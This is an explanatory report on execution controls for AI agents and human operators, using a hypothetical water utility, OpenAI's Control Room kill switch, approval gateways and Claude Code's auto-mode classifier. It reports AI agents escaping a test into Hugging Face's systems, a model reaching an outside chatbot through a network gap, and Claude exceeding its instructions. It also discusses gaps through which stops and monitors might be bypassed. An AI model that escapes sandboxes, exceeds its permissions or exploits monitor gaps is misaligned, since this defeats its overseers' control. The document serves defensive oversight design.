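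Podala Narasimha enforces some rules twice, first at a gateway that every request from an agent has to pass and again in the Kubernetes API server, the central program that accepts all changes to the cluster. The gateway has more information, such as which user asked and what the task is, and can stop a bad request earlier. The API server's check still works if someone steals a credential and bypasses the gateway. Both checks examine a command's content as well as its type, since an agent may have good reason to change the number of running copies of a program but none to reduce it to zero.

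However, the sample rules in the API server apply only to the agents' accounts, so an engineer using a personal account can still reduce the copies to zero. The only insider in his list of adversaries is a low-privilege user who tries to exceed their authority through the agent. He treats the control plane and the software that enforces the rules as trusted. Administrators of those parts can change the locks, so the design protects a cluster from its AI agents far better than from its administrators.

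### Approval for one exact command

When a person approves a command, the software has to make sure that the approved command is the one that runs. In the accelerator assistant at Berkeley, each approval step covers a stage of a plan, and a stage can contain many commands. Podala Narasimha's design ties each approval to a single command.

Suppose an alert shows that the checkout service of an online shop is failing, and an agent proposes restarting it. The gateway holds the request and shows the engineer on call who or what made it, the reason, the exact values in the command and a preview of the changes. It also computes a hash of the command, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the text changes. The engineer's approval is valid only for that hash and expires. If the agent later tries to restart a different service with the same approval, the hashes don't match and the gateway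 blocks the command.

At the utility, a chemist might approve the command "set the dose at the north plant to 1.8 milligrams per litre", valid for ten minutes. Neither the operator nor the assistant could change 1.8 to 18 after the approval. The time limit matters because conditions at the plant change. A dose that was sensible at noon, when muddy river water was coming in, may be wrong by evening.

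An exact match does not prevent someone from reusing one approval for the same command. Repeating "set the dose to 1.8" does no harm, but repeating "raise the dose by 0.2" ten times adds 2 milligrams per litre. The utility should therefore make each approval valid only once, or require commands to state the final value.

Podala Narasimha's design requires approval for only a small part of an agent's work. In production, agents can read data and propose changes without approval, because a person reviews each proposal before it takes effect. Direct changes need approval, and agents cannot delete anything. Limiting approvals this way should reduce approval fatigue, but he still lists fatigue as a risk, along with unwise commands that satisfy every rule. He reports no measurements, so it is unclear how many harmful commands the design would stop or how many useful ones it would delay.

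### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the largest published example of authorization that software must keep renewing. The central service, announced on 9 November 2026, tracks the work AI models do in the company's research infrastructure and can stop it. It covers all research inference, meaning any time a research job runs a model to produce output, including tests, data processing and the practice runs from which models learn.

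OpenAI had reason to want such a system because in July 2026 its agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing frontier model inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then had to review the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume.

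ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how Control Room handles a job. The researcher's code registers the job and receives a job identifier, which it must attach to every request for model output. The inference engine, which runs the model on the company's processors, checks with Control Room before fulfilling a request. If a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped, and the engine refuses the job's next request. According to CIOL, an Indian technology news site, the stop applies to all the models and engines the job uses.

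Jobs in which a model acts as an agent also need an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to go ahead. This requirement resembles two-person approval if someone other than the researcher approves the case. But linking a job to an approved case does not by itself prove that the job does what the case describes.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because researchers write and run their own job code. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the company considers that code too decentralized and changeable to hold critical protections, while inference passes through a few uniform code paths. A bug in a researcher's code therefore can't disable the stop. This works only if all inference goes through engines that make the check, so OpenAI also searches continuously for engines that might bypass it.

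OpenAI's stop takes up to 35 seconds. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* quotes the company's definition, which counts from when Control Room receives the instruction to when the job can make no further progress. OpenAI attributes the delay to a caching layer, which stores recent authorizations to help the service handle the volume of requests, and wants to reduce the delay to zero. Even then, the job's own code may keep running without new output from the model, so a script the model had already started could presumably finish.

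If Control Room fails or an attacker disables it, the engines reject all requests until it is working again, which engineers call failing closed. This suits research, where a pause delays work and costs money but rarely endangers anyone. A water plant could not fail closed for every command, because operators might then be unable to lower a dangerous dose while the server was down. The utility would want the lock to fail closed for raising the dose but keep available the command that returns it to 1.5.

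An episode from September 2026 shows that the 35-second cutoff may matter little. A research model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its network restrictions. A monitor raised an alert about 12 minutes after the request, according to CIOL, or 15 minutes after, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. A person began looking at the alert about three minutes later, but the run continued for roughly two and a half hours after the alert. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the run "did not stop automatically as expected", which left staff unsure whether it should have stopped.

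With Control Room, staff who were just as unsure would have ended the run two and a half hours and 35 seconds after the alert. Control Room would have helped if the monitor had triggered the stop itself, which it can now do in some cases. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's announcement does not explicitly link the new system to the September episode.

According to CIOL, OpenAI has not disclosed independent test results under different operating conditions, the number of jobs that Control Room has stopped, or the number of false alerts that led to a stop. The company has also published no independent security assessment showing that it has closed every way around the system. CIOL reports that, at the time of the announcement, the fail-closed mechanism was already operating for research on frontier models, and OpenAI expected to extend it to the remaining research work within days. The system does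 not cover ChatGPT or other public services, for which OpenAI says it has separate means of taking models offline.

If a researcher is determined to get around a stop, the important details are who can lift it, who approves safety cases and whether a stopped job can register again under a new identifier. A stop that one person can reverse alone is a soft control on that person, however quickly it takes effect.

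### What a second approver is worth

Two-person approval is the only lock in the table that requires another person's active consent, so it is the natural choice for preventing an operator from acting alone. Its value depends almost entirely on how often the second person refuses.

Suppose the utility lets all 40 staff keep the command for an extreme dose but requires a colleague to approve each use. As before, each person has a chance p = 0.5% per year of doing serious harm with the command. If colleagues approve a share q of the harmful requests, each person's chance falls to p × q, and the chance that at least one of n people does serious harm in a year is 1 − (1 − pq)^n.

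| Share of harmful requests that approvers pass | Yearly risk with 40 people | Yearly risk with 5 people |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no real check) | 18% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 16.5% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 0.25% |

An approver who approves 90% of harmful requests barely reduces the risk, even though the records will show two names on every command. An approver who approves only 10% reduces it about as much as taking the command away from 35 of the 40 staff. If the utility does both, the risk falls to about one disaster in 400 years, based on these invented figures.

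Real approvers may be closer to the top of the table than managers expect. The paid testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. This result may not carry over to a control room, because the testers were checking an AI tool's work and had no colleague to face, but it makes a pass rate above one half plausible.

The formula also treats q as a fixed number, but in practice it depends on who is asking. A junior operator will find it hard to refuse a shift leader who writes the rota. In the 1977 runway collision at Tenerife, which killed 583 people, the flight engineer of the KLM aircraft asked whether the other plane had left the runway. The captain, a senior instructor at the airline, answered that it had and continued the take-off. The engineer did not press the point against someone of much higher rank.

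Friendship between operators also weakens the check, but less visibly. Two people who share night shifts for years approve each other's commands many times a day, nearly always rightly, and a careful question starts to seem like an accusation. They may come to approve commands as a courtesy, which would let a saboteur get a harmful command approved without recruiting the other operator.

Shared information can do even more damage, because it can mislead approvers who are careful and independent-minded. Suppose half of the harmful requests are slips, of which approvers pass 10%, and the other half come from a faulty sensor that both people can see, of which they pass 90%. The average is 50%, and the yearly risk is about 9.5%. A third approver who reads the same sensor would catch most of the remaining slips but none of the sensor errors that the second let through. This would reduce the risk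 only to about 8.7%, and adding a second sensor instead would reduce it further.

Automation is another source of shared error. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin describes a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire. Although the robot had malfunctioned earlier, every participant followed it towards a blocked exit instead of using a clearly marked safe route. Htin also discusses the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, in which the pilots did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes after the automatic throttle malfunctioned. Both pilots were qualified, but a second person's check adds little when both people trust the same machine, whether that is an automatic throttle or the utility's AI assistant.

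An operator who can choose the approver can try another colleague after a refusal. If each colleague would approve a harmful request 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of five agrees is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. That would raise the utility's yearly risk from 2% to about 8%. The software should therefore choose the approver and show each new approver any earlier refusal.

The approver should also have to do more than click. Htin recommends what the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price call friction roles, in which a person has to perform a task that slows the decision. In one example, a judge writes down their reasoning on a sentence before seeing a computer's risk score, and the two have to be reconciled if they differ. Similarly, the utility could have the chemist read a separate sensor and enter the dose they expect before the software shows the requested one. After entering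 1.6, the chemist would find it much harder to approve 15 without questioning it.

The separate reading also helps against a determined operator with a convincing story, because the chemist can check whether the contamination exists. The lock still fails if the operator and the chemist are working together, however much information the chemist is given.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons have some of the strictest execution locks, and they show why it matters whom a lock is meant to restrain. The United States began fitting its weapons with permissive action links in the early 1960s, starting with those based in Europe. These are coded locks inside the weapons that prevent anyone without the code from arming them. They protect against thieves, an ally that seizes a weapon stationed on its territory, and a crew that acts without orders.

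Under the two-person concept, at least two authorized people must be present whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon or its critical parts. Each must know enough to recognize when the other is doing something wrong, because a person who can't tell a correct procedure from an incorrect one can watch the work but can't check it. In a missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

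None of this restrains the president, who has sole authority to order the use of US nuclear weapons and doesn't need the agreement of Congress, the defence secretary or a military adviser. The codes confirm that an order comes from the president, and the locks make sure that crews act only on such an order. Other people must still carry out the launch, and officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order. But refusal depends on their judgement under extreme time pressure, and they are trained to act promptly on a valid order. The engineers who designed the locks were not trying to settle the political question of whether one person should have this authority.

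Even the lower-level locks depended on the people who managed them. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that the Air Force kept the unlock codes for its Minuteman missiles set to all zeros until 1977 because commanders worried more about a delayed launch than an unauthorized one. The Air Force has disputed his account. If Blair was right, the locks were in place for years but gave almost no protection against an unauthorized launch by the crews.

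At the water utility, two-person approval could likewise restrain every operator but not the operations manager, who could order both people to sign. If the lock is also meant to stop the manager from acting alone, at least one approver has to come from outside the manager's chain of command, perhaps from the public health authority.

### Where the law requires approval

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act contains an explicit two-person rule, but only for AI systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces in a crowd. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, an organization using such a system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum are exempt where the requirement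 is disproportionate under EU or national law.

The word "separately" addresses the problem of shared judgement, at least on paper. But the rule doesn't extend to dosing pumps or circuit breakers. The Act does class AI systems as high-risk when they serve as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The rest of Article 14 requires effective human oversight of these systems, including the ability to override or stop them, but one person can provide that oversight.

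California's SB 833 would require people to monitor AI systems in critical infrastructure in real time and approve their actions before the systems carry them out. Htin describes it as a legislative proposal. The legislature's two-year session closed at the end of August 2026, so if the bill had not passed by then, its supporters would have to introduce a new one. Even if it became law, it would not restrain an operator who is allowed to approve their own requests to an AI system.

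The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026 after the attack on Hugging Face, would require AI companies to keep a working way to switch off, slow down or pause their models, according to an account published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Control Room provides part of that ability for OpenAI's research work. Neither the bill's requirement nor Control Room makes a company get a second person's consent before a dangerous command runs.

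Htin objects to oversight laws mainly because they require a person to be present without making sure that the person can do the job. When the system fails, the approver takes the blame for something they had no realistic chance of catching. He proposes judging organizations by the Learned Hand formula, a test from American negligence law. Under it, an organization is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss.

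The utility's figures show how much the quality of approval matters under that test. Suppose a disaster would cost $50 million and round-the-clock approvers cost $2 million a year. Approvers who let through 10% of harmful requests reduce the yearly risk by about 16 percentage points, which is worth $8 million a year. Approvers who let through 90% reduce it by less than two points, worth about $0.8 million. Only the first arrangement justifies its cost, and it does so easily, but either would satisfy a law that requires only a person's approval of the command.

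## Notices and conflict warnings

Round-the-clock approvers would cost the utility $2 million a year, while a warning on a screen costs very little and rarely delays anyone. Control systems therefore tend to contain many more notices than locks. But a notice protects the public only if someone reads it and acts differently.

### Six kinds of notice

Notices differ in what they tell people and in whom they tell. The utility could use all six of these:

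| Notice | Possible wording | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | "The utility records every command you give." | Anyone logging on |
| Who holds control | "Desk 2 now controls the north plant." | Everyone who can command that plant |
| Clash with another command | "The AI assistant began lowering this dose four minutes ago." | The operator and whoever is supervising the assistant |
| Clash with the state of the plant | "Valve 6 is closed. This pump needs it open." | The operator |
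| Consequences | "This dose would reach 30,000 homes in about two hours." | The operator |
| Message to someone else | "An operator has requested a dose of 15 at the north plant." | A colleague or supervisor |

Terms of use shown at log-on are least useful when an operator is about to give a dangerous command. NIST's catalogue of security measures includes a notice of this kind, which warns users that the organization may record what they do and that unauthorized use can lead to penalties. Users can't later claim they didn't know this, and the notice may deter someone who fears being caught. But operators see the same text every day, often hours before they give a dangerous command, and it doesn't mention that command.

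A notice of who holds control can prevent a conflict. At a shift change, for example, two operators may each believe the other is watching the north plant, or each believe they are in charge of it.

HSE's *Control room design* recommends that alarms be worded so that operators can tell what caused them and what they need to do. It also recommends that the screen show the result of each action or explain that the result will be late. Delays matter when repeated commands add up. An operator who raises the dose by 0.2 milligrams per litre and sees no change may send the command again, raising the dose by 0.4 in total.

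A message to someone else has the best chance of stopping a determined operator, because the recipient may not share the operator's intention. However, the recipient needs time to act. A colleague who learns within a minute that the dose is 15 milligrams per litre can lower it before the water reaches anyone, but if an operator opens a circuit breaker, the power is already off when the colleague gets the message.

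### Finding a conflict and deciding whose command runs

To find conflicts, the software has to track commands that are still taking effect as well as those waiting to run. Opposite commands to the same equipment, such as opening and closing one valve, are the easiest to detect. If one operator starts a pump while another closes a valve downstream, the software needs a model of the pipes to detect the problem. If two operators each stop two pumps in a network that can spare only three, the software needs a running total of stopped pumps.

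A conflict between a person and an AI assistant is harder to detect when it develops slowly. Suppose the assistant lowers the disinfectant dose at the north plant by 0.1 every ten minutes because the level in the water is slightly too high. An operator who doesn't know this sees the level falling and raises the dose by 0.1 each time. Every command is small, permitted and sensible given what its sender knows. The software can detect the conflict only if it checks for two sources that keep moving the same value in opposite directions.

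After detecting a conflict, the system still needs a rule for whose command should run. The simplest rule is that the latest command replaces the earlier one. That may suit two people sitting side by side, but an assistant that can send ten commands a second would nearly always have sent the latest command.

Another rule allows control from only one place at a time. SOLAS, the international convention on safety at sea, requires this for remote control of a ship's propulsion, with an indicator at each location showing which one is in control. Many pumps and breakers have a switch for selecting local or remote control, so a mechanic working on the machine can block commands from the control room.

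Airbus cockpits combine a conflict warning with a way to claim priority. The two pilots' control sticks have no mechanical link, so neither pilot can feel what the other is doing. If both move their sticks at once, the flight computers add the two inputs and the pilots hear the words "dual input". Either pilot can then press a button to disable the other's stick, and the last to press has control.

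The utility would do better to let a command to return to 1.5 milligrams per litre take priority, whoever sends it, and to give people priority over the AI assistant in other conflicts. Giving people priority in every conflict is the right choice when the assistant has misread a sensor, but it would keep a poisonous dose in place if an operator set one and the assistant tried to lower it.

Paragraph 5.2.6 of the *Guidelines for the on-board use and application of computers* says, "Conflicting control interventions should be prevented by means of interlocks or warnings." It adds that the crew should be able to recognize which control is active. The Maritime Safety Committee of the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, approved the guidelines in December 1998 for computers that perform essential functions on ships, such as steering and propulsion. The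 sentence on conflicting interventions often appears without its source. For example, a page in the online library of the Nippon Foundation, a Japanese charity, reproduces it without naming a publisher.

A warning, unlike an interlock, leaves the outcome to the people involved. That is often enough on a ship's bridge, where two officers giving opposite commands usually both want to avoid a collision. It is not enough if one of them is determined to go ahead.

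Other parts of the guidelines are stricter. Where pressing a key could create danger, the Maritime Safety Committee wants the design to require more than a single action, for example a key lock or two keys. Where a process moves too fast for a person to prevent damage, the committee wants the system to intervene automatically. An AI assistant can make many conflicts develop too fast for a person to prevent damage, even if the plant itself is slow.

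In an appendix on cargo-loading software, the committee chose warnings over blocks. If an officer enters more cargo than a tank can hold, the program should point this out but accept the entry, since special loading conditions may require unusual figures. This is reasonable for a program that only calculates, because a wrong entry moves no cargo and the officer can correct it before loading starts.

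### Why most warnings are false alarms

Suppose the utility installs software that warns staff about 95% of dangerous commands and 5% of harmless ones. In an average month, it would flag 9.5 of the 10 dangerous commands and 499.5 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Staff would therefore see about 509 warnings a month, of which 1.9% would be for dangerous commands.

In general, if b is the share of commands that are dangerous, s the share of dangerous commands that set off a warning and f the share of harmless ones that do, then the share of warnings that are right is

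sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

When b is as small as one in a thousand, false alarms make up most of the total even if f is low.

Each of the 40 staff sees about 13 warnings a month, but a correct one only about every four months. Someone who ignored every warning would be right 98% of the time, and staff would learn this within a few months on the job.

People find it hard to keep looking for a danger after finding nothing 50 times in a row, which explains ignored warnings better than lack of time does. At a minute each, reading all 509 warnings would take the staff eight and a half hours a month in total, or about 13 minutes per person, which is very little time to spend on catching nine disasters.

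Improving the detection rate hardly changes this. The utility would gain much more by reducing false alarms or by checking fewer commands:

| Design | Warnings per month | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Original software | 509 | 1.9% |
| Detects every dangerous command | 510 | 2.0% |
| Flags 0.5% of harmless commands instead of 5% | 59 | 16% |
| Checks only the 200 commands a month that change a dose or a limit | 19 | 50% |

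The last row assumes that all 10 dangerous commands are among the 200. If the inventory of commands is wrong and one of the 10 is outside the 200, nobody gets a warning about it. The 95% is also an average over slips, mistakes and deliberate acts. An operator who knows the warning rules can keep each command just below the threshold, so the rate for deliberate acts could be much lower.

False alarms can lead clinicians to override alerts automatically and miss the ones that could prevent harm, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* attributes this to a shift from deliberate analysis to quick rules of thumb. It cites a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater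 loss of vigilance than nurses who received fewer than 10. However, the nurses rated their own vigilance, and those with the most alerts may also have had the sickest patients and the hardest shifts.

### A test of approval fatigue

Anthropic published a more direct test in August 2026, using its programming tool Claude Code. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was different, so approving the request did no damage. 143 testers (13.6%) refused. An automated check that Anthropic offers as a replacement for permission requests blocked 89% of the same commands.

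Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this drop, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been less careful from the start, since people who click quickly get through more prompts. Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have had a habit of approving prompts in other software, or they may not have understood the commands.

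Anthropic was studying its own product and used the results to justify changing it. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code or systems at stake, so they could reasonably have assumed that nothing serious would happen. An operator whose family drinks the utility's water has more reason to read the prompt. But if the utility's approvers did no better than these testers, they would let through about 86% of harmful requests, and two-person approval would barely reduce the risk.

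Anthropic's figures from everyday use are harder to interpret. Users reject only 3% of permission prompts, and the company takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. But careful people would also approve almost everything if almost everything were safe. At the utility, where one command in a thousand is dangerous, someone who judged every command correctly would refuse only 0.1% of them.

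Plans are a more informative comparison. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval before starting a piece of work, so they are clearly willing to refuse some requests. Plans come up less often than permission prompts, and each one covers a whole piece of work. The user probably has an opinion about how to do that work, so many of the rejected plans were probably harmless and the user just preferred another approach. The 39% suggests that people read plans, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous ones they catch.

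### Medication alerts and infusion pumps

Hospitals have much more data on ignored warnings, because prescribing software records what clinicians do after each alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of alerts about problems such as allergies, excessive doses and dangerous drug combinations, and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, focused on drug interaction alerts and estimated an overall override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%).

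Many of these overrides were good decisions. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. Clinicians often explained that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. A high override rate can therefore mean that the alerts are poor, that the clinicians are careless, or both. All five studies that looked at harm from inappropriate overrides reported an increase in harm.

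Alerts can help even when clinicians override most of them. If they override 80%, the software still changes one decision in five. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) found that 58 of 69 studies reported better prescribing. Randomized trials, which are more reliable, found a benefit less often (8 of 13) than the other studies (50 of 56), most of which compared prescribing before and after a hospital introduced alerts. Most of the 69 studies fell short of the review's quality criteria, and few measured whether patients were healthier.

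These rates mostly concern alerts that a clinician can dismiss. Hospitals also use hard controls, which Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, call hard stops. An eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai used both kinds and one in between. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, examined 123,914 prescriptions that its software flagged in 2024:

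| Level of alert | What the physician had to do | Prescriptions flagged | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or write a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The differences are very large, but the hospital didn't assign the levels at random, so physicians may have had better grounds for ignoring the problems that led only to a reminder. The type of problem also mattered. The system stopped 68% of prescriptions with a questionable dose or frequency but only 1.7% of those in which the drug didn't match the diagnosis. A physician can correct a dose in seconds, but changing the drug may mean rethinking the treatment.

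When physicians gave a written reason, only 3% of the flagged prescriptions were stopped, so the requirement did little to deter those willing to write one. A utility that asks operators to explain an extreme dose should expect a similar result with determined operators, although the written reasons may help investigators later.

Smart infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein, have both soft and hard limits. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) covers 35,738 infusions at a hospital in Bogotá in 2023. Staff overrode soft limits 9,995 times, and hard limits blocked staff 5,589 times. These counts don't give an override rate, because the study doesn't report how often nurses lowered the dose in response to a soft warning.

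The highest blocked attempt for the sedative midazolam was 200 milligrams per hour, against a hard limit of 15. For noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure, the hard limit was 0.8 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the blocked attempts ranged from 0.9 to 280. The limit blocks an entry of 280, which is almost certainly a typing error or a mix-up of units, but it also blocks 0.9, which could be a deliberate choice for a very sick patient.

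Even the hard limits didn't cover the 34% of infusions that staff ran in a basic mode, in which the pump has no record of the drug and so can't apply that drug's limits. Limits also miss wrong values within the normal range. The research protocol *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* cites a hospital survey by Husch and colleagues, who found 37 infusions at the wrong rate and 14 with the wrong drug. They estimated that stand-alone smart pumps would have prevented only one of these errors. The utility's dose cap also allows this kind of error, such as a dose of 2.5 milligrams per litre when the operator meant 1.5.

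### The Hawaii missile alert

On 13 January 2018, people across Hawaii received a false alert on their phones, televisions and radios that a ballistic missile was on its way. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) gave the first detailed account for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator.

At 8:05 a.m., a supervisor at the state's emergency management agency started an unannounced drill by phoning the officers on duty and playing a recording. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included "this is not a drill", a phrase from the script for a real attack. The officer at the alert terminal reported hearing only that phrase. The officer chose the live alert template from a menu, and the software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The officer clicked yes, and the alert went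 out at 8:07.

The prompt delayed the alert by no more than a couple of minutes. It could not have exposed the error, because the officer was sure the threat was real. Wiley was careful about describing the officer's belief, because the officer had refused an interview and the FCC knew of the belief only from a written statement that the agency passed on. The FCC's final report accepted this account, and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error* quotes its finding that the employee "believed that the missile threat was real".

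The prompt was badly designed because it used the same wording for tests and live alerts and didn't show the text of the message. Staff also sent both kinds from the same screen with the same log-in. The maritime guidelines had recommended 20 years earlier that systems clearly indicate when a training mode is active. Better wording would help an officer who meant to send a test and picked the wrong template. But this officer would probably have confirmed even a prompt that read "This will tell everyone in Hawaii that a missile is coming", because they wanted to send that warning.

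The officer who sent the alert did not know that a drill was under way. The other officers in the room had heard the word "exercise" and knew there was no threat, but they learned of the alert only when the sender's phone sounded at 8:08. A message to them before the alert went out might have stopped it. An FCC official told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring a second officer's sign-off would have prevented the false alert, because only the sender thought the event was real.

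The agency cancelled further transmission at 8:12, but this didn't remove the alert from phones that had already received it. It had no correction ready and took until 8:45, 38 minutes after the false alert, to send one through the same systems. Afterwards, the agency suspended missile drills, required two officers to validate every alert and test, prepared a correction template, and asked its supplier to separate tests from live alerts more clearly.

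### Features that make a notice more effective

The utility can make its warnings rarer, more specific or visible to more people. The evidence that rarer warnings help is suggestive but indirect. The testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, and the British nurses with more alerts reported less vigilance, but neither study shows what would happen if the same people received fewer warnings. TechTarget, reporting on the review by Powers and colleagues, mentions a study in which users accepted hard stops well, probably because the stops were infrequent.

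A few bad rules can cause a large share of unnecessary warnings. The study *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts that a large teaching hospital classed as very severe. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. One combination of two types of blood thinner triggered almost half of all the alerts, so fixing that rule could remove many interruptions. The utility could look for similar rules by listing the warnings its staff override most often and checking whether the staff were right.

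Clinicians tend to override specific warnings less often, though the comparisons are between different drugs and clinics. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of these warnings, less than half the rate that O'Sullivan and colleagues found for drug interaction warnings. But they overrode 60% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and only about 4% when the patient had not. Clinicians apparently gave the genetic result much less weight when they had reason to think the patient tolerated the drug.

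Clinicians may override even a specific alert if they need to do something else first. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease 59.6% of the time. Their most common reason was wanting to measure the blood pressure again, which is often sensible. None of these studies isolates the effect of stating an action's consequences, so they provide no direct evidence for the utility's "30,000 homes" message.

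Notifying someone other than the person giving the command has a clearer rationale, and there is some evidence that it works. At the teaching hospital, pharmacists reviewed prescribers' overrides and recommended a change in 3.2% of them. Prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations, even though they had already dismissed the software's alert. The pharmacists' advice changed about 25 in every 1,000 overrides they reviewed. They must have succeeded partly by picking the cases that mattered, as a good colleague in a control room would.

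In Shanghai, when pharmacists agreed with the software and objected to a prescription, physicians accepted the objection in 160 of 220 cases. In the other 60, physicians could override the objection by writing a reason, and they issued 58 of those prescriptions.

The Shanghai system also issued the prescription if the pharmacist didn't respond within 30 seconds, and Tang and colleagues report that 295 of 1,384 reviews timed out. If the utility used the same setting, an operator could wait until the supervisor left the desk and then get an extreme dose through in 30 seconds.

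## Using an AI system to check commands

The utility could have a second AI system check each command before it runs, instead of depending on a supervisor who may have left the desk. The best-documented checker is auto mode in Claude Code, where a separate AI model reviews the commands Claude tries to run. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode unless someone has chosen another setting.

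### How auto mode decides

According to the tool's documentation, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the tool applies fixed rules first. Users and administrators can write rules that allow a command, forbid it or make the tool ask for approval, and a matching rule usually decides the outcome. If no rule matches, the tool lets Claude read data and edit most files in the project's folder. It sends everything else to the classifier, the AI model that checks commands.

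Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier works in two stages. A quick filter answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. Commands that pass the filter run immediately. If the filter flags a command, the model rereads the same material, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. When the classifier blocks a command, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the tool goes back to asking the user.

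The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's commands, but not Claude's explanations or the output of earlier commands. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that Claude can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and it withholds the output because an attacker may have hidden instructions in it.

In a water plant, this design would also keep useful information from the checker. Suppose an operator asks the assistant to bring the disinfectant back to normal, and the assistant responds to a faulty sensor by trying to set the dose to 15 milligrams per litre. The checker would not receive the false reading, so it couldn't be misled by it, but it also couldn't tell whether a valve was closed. Claude Code partly solves a similar problem by checking for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and passing the result to the classifier. The utility could likewise give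 the checker a few readings from sensors that the assistant can't alter.

### False blocks and misses

A checker can block a harmless command or miss a dangerous one. Anthropic measured both errors in early 2026:

| Commands tested | Error | Quick filter alone | Filter and slower review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real commands from Anthropic staff sessions | Harmless command blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
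| 52 real cases of Claude exceeding its instructions | Dangerous command missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out | Dangerous command missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower review released about 95% of the harmless commands that the filter had flagged. It also released about 11% of the flagged commands in which Claude had exceeded its instructions, which raised the miss rate.

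The 17% is about nine misses in 52 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

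The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 for those tests and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that the classifier had missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study of paid testers. Apollo Research also spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, so the company had not just fitted the classifier to known examples. However, a checker can miss fewer attacks by blocking more commands, and Anthropic did not report a new false-block rate with these results.

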